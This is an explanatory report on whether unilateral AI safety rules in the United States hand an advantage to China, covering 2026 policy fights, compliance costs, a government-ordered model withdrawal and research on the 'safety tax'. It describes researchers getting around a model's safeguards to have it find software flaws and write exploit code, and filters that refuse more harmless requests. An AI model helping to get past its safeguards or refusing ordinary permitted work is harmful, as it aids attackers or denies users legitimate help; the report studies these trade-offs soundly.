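# Whether unilateral AI safety regulation hands an advantage to foreign rivals

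## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue that a country that binds its own developers will lose ground to foreign rivals that do not. The country is usually the United States, and the rival is usually China. In this debate, a safety rule is a legal requirement, meant to prevent serious harm, that AI developers test a model, disclose information about it, report incidents, submit to audits or hold back a release. Such a rule is unilateral when one country adopts it without a matching commitment from its rivals. The two sides disagree about how much ground a country loses to its rivals because of its own safety rules.

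The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, and the same model can then write software, answer medical questions or look for security holes. Training one takes compute, meaning processing power, which developers get by running large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. They also need compute to run the finished model for users. The main American frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and ByteDance. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, measured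 in months or in scores on capability tests. In May 2026 the news site Semafor called the American lead over China "tenuous", while noting that China was still trying to end its dependence on the West for advanced chips.

### The executive order of 2026

The clearest recent use of the argument came that same month. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and limited access to a small group of partners. The White House drafted an executive order in response. President Donald Trump invited the heads of the big AI companies to watch him sign it on 21 May, then called the ceremony off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an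 executive order on AI*.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly concerned the government's own defences against AI-assisted hacking, including a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and patching software flaws. One section let developers ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", a label that the National Security Agency (NSA) would tie to classified tests of hacking ability. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Every step was optional, and a clause barred agencies from treating the section as authority for a mandatory licence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already ran voluntary tests of leading models. The draft created no legal duty for any developer, so it contained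 no safety rule in the strict sense, but worry about the lead over China was still enough to stop it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI in March, did the most to stop the order. According to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, Sacks warned Trump that the reviews could slow innovation and make the United States lose the race to China. He also feared that companies would in practice need approval before every release, that even small updates would have to wait, and that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not wait, and that a later president could write different rules whatever this order contained. Some of them argued that China was a reason to have the reviews, because without them it could manipulate the new models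 to attack the United States.

Sacks's worry about licensing had some basis. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that only a week earlier, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested the government would review models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him for it.

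Accounts differ on who else lobbied. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post's sources put those calls on Thursday afternoon, and Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". The evidence for Sacks's part is much firmer. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the draft. More than 60 of Trump's own prominent supporters had signed a letter that week asking for a stricter policy, under which the government would test and approve powerful models before release. The companies' support could be a sign that the draft would have placed little burden on them. Sacks has a different explanation for why companies ask for rules, which is that established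 firms want to hobble newer ones.

On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order after all, without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the two texts and found them nearly identical. The one change he identified in the review process was a cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative media site NewsBusters, but the May draft had contained the same prohibition. The only visible effect of the lobbying was therefore to shorten an optional review. Press reports generally described the 30 days as running before a model's public release. In the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), they run before its release to other trusted partners, which may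 come well before the public release.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "fiction". Thierer has a point, because the government has other ways to restrict AI companies. That same month it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government relied on export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI.

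The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had still not published it on 10 September, according to the network's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, the heads of the largest companies signed another pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking it. Within days, he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). For now, any binding American rule would therefore be unilateral.

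### Who makes the argument

Trump returned to the theme in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want the country to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China", which he called a national security threat. Some years earlier, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has long been influential in national security circles, had said, "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

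These are three separate claims. Trump's is about how much the winner stands to gain, and Schmidt's is about how the rival behaves. Johnson's is compatible with a good deal of regulation, provided it is not too burdensome. The argument predates current AI models. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks, which quoted Schmidt in 2023, traced it through earlier disputes over technology law. Zuckerberg told Congress at a data privacy hearing that American companies needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors, and in 2021 a trade association for the big technology firms used the same reasoning against antitrust bills.

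Some defenders of regulation accept that it can put companies at a disadvantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, conceded that a 90-day window was "a real cost in a fast-moving race", since a company that takes part ships later than one that stays out. They thought the cybersecurity threat justified the delay. Their main reply was that a country without settled rules will write them in a hurry after an accident, so the choice is between regulation that is "well thought out and contestable today" and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later".

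### The six premises

Navigating AI Risks reduces the argument to two questions: is regulation desirable, given its effect on innovation, and is the American lead big enough to absorb that effect? It concludes that the choice between regulating and competing "may be a false dilemma". But these questions combine several issues that a fair test must separate. In its strongest form, the case against a given rule rests on six premises.

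1. The rule imposes a real cost. Developers have to lose money, staff time, speed or capability that they would otherwise have kept. If they already do what the rule requires, or could do it for next to nothing, the rule cannot move the lead and the argument stops here.

2. The cost is large beside the lead. A rule can be a nuisance to the companies it covers and still be too small to affect which country is ahead. If this premise fails, what remains is the ordinary complaint that a regulation is wasteful, which may be a good complaint but has little to do with China.

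3. The rival bears no similar burden. Only the difference between the two countries' burdens shifts the lead. If Chinese developers lose as much time to their own government's demands as American developers lose to theirs, the two losses cancel.

4. The rule binds domestic developers only. If a country can apply its rule to every model on sale in its market, foreign companies gain no advantage there. They would still be free of it at home and in third countries, so the failure of this premise weakens the argument without finishing it off.

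5. The rule brings no offsetting gain in security or adoption. A rule might make models harder to steal or customers readier to use them. Any such gain comes off the cost, and if it is large enough the rule widens the lead.

6. Falling behind is worse than the harm the rule prevents. Here the argument moves from a forecast to a judgement about what to do. If the harm is worse, a country should accept the loss of ground, even if everything else in the argument is true.

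Some arithmetic shows how the first five fit together. Suppose a rule delays American developers by *d* months. Their rivals lose *r* months to their own government's rules or to American ones that reach them, and the Americans regain *g* months because the rule improves security or widens use. The United States loses ground if *d* is greater than *r* + *g*, but it loses first place only if *d* − *r* − *g* is greater than its lead. With a hypothetical six-month lead, a two-month delay with no offsets leaves a lead of four months. Johnson's phrase about losing "our edge" could mean that the lead shrinks or that it disappears, and the two claims need very different evidence.

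The strongest case against a rule does not require certainty about every premise. If coming second in AI would be a disaster for a country, even a modest chance that a rule would cause this is a serious reason to oppose it, and a small setback matters more when the country's lead is thin. The same reasoning can also support a rule, since even a modest chance of a catastrophic accident is a serious reason to have one.

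### Three kinds of rule

The word "regulation" covers at least three kinds of law, and how well the six premises hold depends on the kind. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these laws as one thing.

Disclosure and testing rules require developers to check their models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans and report accidents. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that are largely of this type. For developers, complying means paperwork, staff time and perhaps a delay before release. Navigating AI Risks expected reporting and audit requirements to have "a minimal impact on the pace of research and development", but offered no measurement to support this.

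Rules on users govern what a bank, employer or hospital may do with an AI system. The law firm Pillsbury mentions one example, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which xAI has challenged in court with the Justice Department intervening. Such a law may also place duties on the companies that build the system. But an employer's own duties are the same whether its software runs on an American or a Chinese model, so to that extent the fourth premise fails. The danger for the country is that its firms and public services adopt AI more slowly, though its best models may be no weaker.

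Limits on development, such as a cap on training compute or a compulsory pause, restrict how fast or how far companies may push the technology itself. Amodei called for a slowdown of this kind, but he wanted democratic governments to coordinate it and negotiate it with China. Such a limit is meant to slow developers down, so nobody needs to prove that it holds them back.

Testing rules and limits on development also cause different kinds of delay. If a company gives the government each finished model 90 days before release and keeps working on the next one, every model reaches customers up to three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. A rule that slows development by 10 per cent would put the company a little over one month behind by the end of the first year, about two and a half months behind by the end of the second, and further behind every year after that. Opponents of the May draft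 tended to speak as if its delay would accumulate in the same way. It could, if late releases left a company without the revenue it needs for more compute, or if reviews backed up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government had the staff to review so many at once.

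A licence to release falls between testing and a limit on development. If the regulator must answer within a month and can refuse only on narrow grounds, a licence differs little from a testing duty. A regulator that can take as long as it likes, or refuse for any reason, controls the pace of the whole industry. Sacks objected to the May draft largely because he expected a voluntary preview to become this second kind of licence.

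## What do safety rules cost the companies they cover?

In the United States, the main safety rules come from the states, since the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), on the payments news site The Paypers, compares the three state laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

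| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
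| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| AI Act (European Union) | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation for all; for the largest models also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |

The 10²⁶ threshold counts operations, the individual steps of arithmetic done in training a model. Reaching it cost roughly $100 million in 2023, when legislators and regulators took it up, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A safety framework is a company's description of how it checks its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The leading developers were writing these documents before any state required them,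 so they had already taken on some of the costs described below.

### Direct costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of safety testing. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay more than nonprofits, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do its own testing. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would be about 0.1 per cent of the training cost at most. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He thought the next demands would be outside audits and a way to track where chips are,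 and guessed that these would add "maybe another 1%", though he said he did not know the details.

The estimated cost of GPT-6 is the least reliable figure here. Anthropic's accounts, which became public when the company prepared to sell shares this autumn, suggest that the estimate was too high. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, both for training and for serving customers. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to a leaked statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A single training run costing $25 billion or more would have used up most of either budget.

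Alexander's ratio still holds after the correction. Spending $25 million a year on testing would equal about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill and about 0.13 per cent of its research and development spending, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. The share is also likely to fall, because testing budgets would have to grow extremely fast to keep up with compute spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and $9.9 billion in the third. Tully puts the company's infrastructure deals at $630 billion in total, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments.

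The extra 1 per cent for audits looks generous by the same measure. At Anthropic's current rate of research spending, it would be nearly $200 million a year, enough to pay for a great many auditors. But the 1 per cent figure is a guess, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.

An older estimate dates from 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament proposed an Article 28b that would have required developers of general-purpose models to bring in independent experts, document their systems and set up quality management. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict rules for these models, estimated the cost of complying in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It included five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (€101,162), and paperwork and quality management (€360,000). The total was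 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. For a model a hundred times larger, the cost rose to about €1.4 million but fell to 0.07 per cent of the investment, because the investment grew much faster.

The Future Society called the assumptions in its memo conservative, and some were, such as including the cost of a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. But the memo understated compliance costs as a percentage of each model's cost, because it counted the full price of the chips used to train the model, although a company will use the same chips again for other models. Counting only a fair share of that price would raise the percentages, perhaps several times over, but the figure for the largest models would still be well under 1 per cent. The legislators eventually settled on different wording, so the memo is best read as an estimate for a strict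 rule that never took effect.

Most of the much larger figures in circulation concern other laws. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) looked at new rules under California's consumer privacy law. The state's economists had estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess its privacy risks, at a cost of about $6,800. If it used automated systems to make important decisions about people, it would need up to another 360 hours of programming, or about $33,000. The economists' first-year totals were $207 million for the risk assessments and $835 million for the automated systems, but those costs could fall on as many as 52,000 businesses, while SB 53 covers a handful of companies.

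Rinehart suspected that the official estimates of hours were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to make their own estimates in the role of a compliance officer. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessment, several times the official number. ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, a range that includes the official number. The gap looks large in dollars, with Grok's upper estimate for the rules on automated decisions reaching $177 billion over ten years.

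The ten-year totals are hard to trust. Rinehart values the official figures for risk assessment at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the yearly costs, $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine, add up to less than $800 million. The hours are more useful, but nobody checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's records, and Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic". He is right that official numbers are unreliable. A federal review he cites found that one agency had understated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million and another had overstated the time by more than 12 million hours.

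One proposed rule in Rinehart's study does cover frontier developers. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours per company, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, and trade associations told the department that its figure was much too low. If Claude's estimate is right and lawyers do all the work at $101 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed, each company would spend about $115,000 a year, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every minute and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

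### Friction and growth

Counting only direct costs could miss much of the burden of safety rules. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's individual points but rejects his overall conclusion. Comparing a testing budget with a training budget makes sense only if the testers can work without affecting anyone else, and Krishnan thinks no organisation works like that. Engineers wait for approvals, sit in meetings, and drop ideas that would be tedious to get past the lawyers. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department. He thinks the strain they put on the business is far greater than their share of the staff.

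If compliance occupies 1 per cent of a company's staff and slows everybody else by 5 per cent, the company loses almost 6 per cent of its output, about six times what its accounts would show. Krishnan adds that speed matters more in AI than in most industries, especially if each generation of models helps to build the next. He also worries that more compliance will put off the brilliant 22-year-olds the companies want to hire.

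Good evidence from outside AI shows that the cost of preparing a document can be a poor measure of the burden it imposes. American law requires the federal government to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes major actions, such as building a highway. *Automated Compliance* cites a 2014 federal report that put the cost of a statement at between $250,000 and $2 million. The average statement took 1,675 days, or about four and a half years, to complete, and for a big project that delay matters far more than the money.

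Krishnan's argument is weaker when applied to AI. He does not measure the strain that Facebook's lawyers cause, and he accepts that they may prevent enough trouble to justify it. Those lawyers also advise on everything the company does, from advertising to acquisitions, whereas SB 53 mainly affects the people who test and release models. Alexander had already allowed for friction. His figure of a thousandth covered the direct cost, and he raised it tenfold to account for complexity and delay, although he based the increase on private conversations with an unknown number of people. He also considered what would follow if he were wrong by another factor of ten.

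Krishnan says the big developers already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. A law that requires the same work does not add to whatever friction that work already causes, but it does remove the option of skipping it when a release is running late. Companies value that option most when a competitor is close behind, so the rules may burden them least in ordinary times and most in a tight race. The rules may also do the most good in a tight race, because developers are most likely to skip safety work when they are in a hurry.

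The evidence on recruitment is only anecdotal. A reader who knows many researchers in the field commented on Krishnan's essay that nearly all of them want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic, the company best known for caution. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and scale faster. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic had called for "strong regulation" of frontier developers a few months earlier. The warning suggests that the company takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

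Krishnan's other objection is that small duties grow. He points to financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, where sensible first steps led to an apparatus that kept expanding. Nuclear power is an even more discouraging case. *Automated Compliance* reports that quality-control requirements have raised the cost of concrete in nuclear plants by an estimated 23 per cent and of steel by 41 per cent. Regulation of this kind changes how companies build the product, and paperwork is a minor part of the expense.

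AI law has already expanded somewhat, as Krishnan fears. Alexander expected campaigners to ask for outside audits next, and Illinois enacted them in July 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident that California lets them report in 15 days. But SB 53 itself replaced a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the White House cut its optional review of new models from 90 days to 30. Krishnan grants that most current proposals do not seem heavy enough to do serious damage, and he asks people to argue about particular rules instead of regulation in general. His point about growth is a reason to examine each new duty closely and to be wary of laws that let an agency add duties without going back to the legislature, but it is much less useful for judging what current laws cost.

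### Small firms and automation

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. In The Future Society's figures, the same duties took nearly 20 times as large a share of the investment in the smallest model as in the largest. Alexander's $25 million would be 5 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but less than 0.1 per cent for one the size of Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

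Lawmakers have dealt with this by exempting smaller firms. In California and New York, most of these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up is free of them until it reaches that size. The exemption also weakens David Sacks's theory that established companies ask for rules to hobble newer ones, at least for laws written this way.

A company that crosses a regulatory threshold takes on the whole burden at once. A threshold based on compute also covers smaller and smaller companies over time, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations keeps getting cheaper. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by applying only to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. A revenue test can similarly exempt smaller companies, though it can miss a well-funded company that has a dangerous model and few customers.

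AI could also cut the cost of complying with AI laws. *Automated Compliance*, whose two authors generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, predicts that AI agents will take over much of the work: running safety tests, attacking other models to find weaknesses, drafting reports, tracking changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. Some frontier developers already automate part of their testing. The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools could do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This would help smaller firms most, since they can't afford a large legal staff.

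Automation does less to answer Krishnan's objection. Some tests need human judgement, and a manager who has to approve a release still has to read the report, however quickly an AI wrote it. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. *Automated Compliance* accepts this, and gives the example of a rule that would stop developers from distributing the weights (the trained parameters) of their most advanced models for six months. As AI takes over the paperwork, waiting will probably account for a growing share of what safety rules cost.

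### Delay

SB 53 sets no waiting period. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day of release. The law therefore delays a release only if the testing behind the report takes longer than the testing the company would have done anyway.

How long testing takes depends largely on how many people do it. The Future Society assumed a team of five, which would need three months for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and more than five months for one trained with 10²⁶. Anthropic used far more people on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own teams, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Twenty people working full time could do 3,000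 hours of testing in about a month.

Companies can do much of the required safety work while they develop a model. They can check an unfinished model for dangerous abilities during training, though they cannot fully test its safeguards until it is nearly ready. Other teams can work on the next model during that final testing, so the delay need not grow with each release.

The two kinds of work are not fully separate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from various teams, which took them off other work. Krishnan describes this friction, and it is probably the main way testing one model slows down the next. But Anthropic chose to do this, and a company that chooses this much testing would lose little from a law that required less.

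### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

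The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been public for three days and then unavailable for 19, returned the next day. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, which the order did not cover. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor. The administration saw the matter differently. Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" the problem (FutureSearch,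 *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic has not published a figure for what the withdrawal cost. In its prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), it warns that the government could do the same again and that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm". The accounts show no obvious damage. The withdrawal fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when revenue rose to $11.6 billion from about $4.7 billion in the first. Growth slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, but by then Fable was back. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI,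 unpopular Anthropic models and customers' dislike of Fable's data rules, among other things. Under those rules, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a safety measure that it acknowledges carries "real costs" with customers.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to isolate the order's effect by comparing its forecasts from before and after it. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the risk of a bad outcome grew. The chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and the market value it had a nine-in-ten chance of exceeding fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Once the government lifted the order, that value recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about a month earlier than FutureSearch had expected even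 before the withdrawal. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the accounts. A short interruption did little lasting harm, and investors worried more about a long one.

Other costs are harder to express in money. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with the official testers and a significant share of compute for their research. Other developers may have to spend money too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider whether they need a way to establish their users' nationality.

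The government did all of this under export control law, not a safety rule. Opponents of regulation can still cite it as a preview of licensing, in which officials stop a release on thin evidence and the company has to negotiate to resume it. Anthropic warned at the time that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets a fair, transparent process and is based on technical facts. Such a law would also have costs, and their size would depend mostly on how quickly officials had to decide and how much evidence they needed.

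## Does making a model safer make it less capable?

Testing and paperwork take up a developer's time but don't change the model. Measures that change the model, or limit what it will do for users, could be a bigger disadvantage. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might also refuse harmless ones or reason less well, and the filters around it need extra computing power. Researchers call these losses the alignment tax, or safety tax. If the losses are large, a country that requires these measures will have weaker models than a rival that doesn't, even if its paperwork requirements are light.

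To measure the tax, researchers usually take one model and give it the same tests before and after safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the tax is a subtraction:

*tax* = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 70 per cent before safety training and 67 per cent afterwards has lost three points. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax, and *SAVeR²* (2026) includes this condition in its definition.

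Exam scores can miss another kind of loss, because a model may keep all its knowledge but refuse to share it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) therefore measures how much less useful a model's answers to harmless requests are than those of a version without safety training. Developers also measure how much computing a safeguard adds to each answer.

Few of these figures come from the strongest models. Anthropic's public test results for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, don't include a version without safety training. Outsiders have to measure how safety training affects capability on smaller open-weight models, which they can retrain.

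### Early experiments

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety training can use the same method, with people preferring a refusal when the request is dangerous.

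*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the safety tax, in 2021. They found that mild measures, such as showing a model examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not hurt the performance of large models.

OpenAI found a clearer loss a year later. Long Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the model's scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, which removed much but not all of the loss. Human judges still preferred InstructGPT's answers by a wide margin. They even preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

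Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF badly hurt the performance of their small models, but that their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better on most tests. They also found that training a model to be harmless conflicted with training it to be helpful.

Much of the training that makes a model safer also makes it worth paying for, so a company would do most of that training without any law. But a company could train its model to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful requests, and it might save something by doing so.

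Researchers still disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must fall when the other rises. Bai's larger models support this second view because the loss disappeared in them, which means it can't be inevitable.

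### Reasoning models

The question came up again in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a long chain of reasoning in one version of the training data and a short, fixed piece of text in the other. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

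| Version of the model | Average score on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they also erased all the model's gains from learning to reason. The model probably learned to stop thinking early, including on mathematics problems, because it saw the same few words of thinking 1,000 times. The long refusals did much less damage to its reasoning but only halved the share of harmful answers.

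These are large losses, but the method was crude. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and used only harmful questions. OpenAI had mixed in ordinary problems three years earlier to preserve its model's other skills, but Huang and colleagues did not. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. The competition mathematics test has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent after training on the long refusals was a difference of three answers.

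Their results for two other models suggest that the size of the loss depends on how well the training data suits the model. A model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on the science test after training on the long refusals, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because the refusals came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled its own reasoning. The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, so the training made it less capable without making it safer.

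Later work has mostly looked for methods that reduce capability less. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does some of the safety training earlier, by adding synthetic text to the data on which the model first learns, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. These results show that the loss of capability depends heavily on technique, so a figure from one experiment is a poor guide to how much capability would be lost under a law. They don't prove that safety training leaves the largest commercial models just as capable.

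### Filters

Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers against written rules about what to allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

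The computing needed to run the safeguards is the more serious of the two for a company short of chips, because the company could otherwise use those chips for research. It may also be easier to reduce. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system in which a check that uses very little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. Of the four designs the paper compares, this one was the hardest to get around and used the least computing.

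### Readable reasoning

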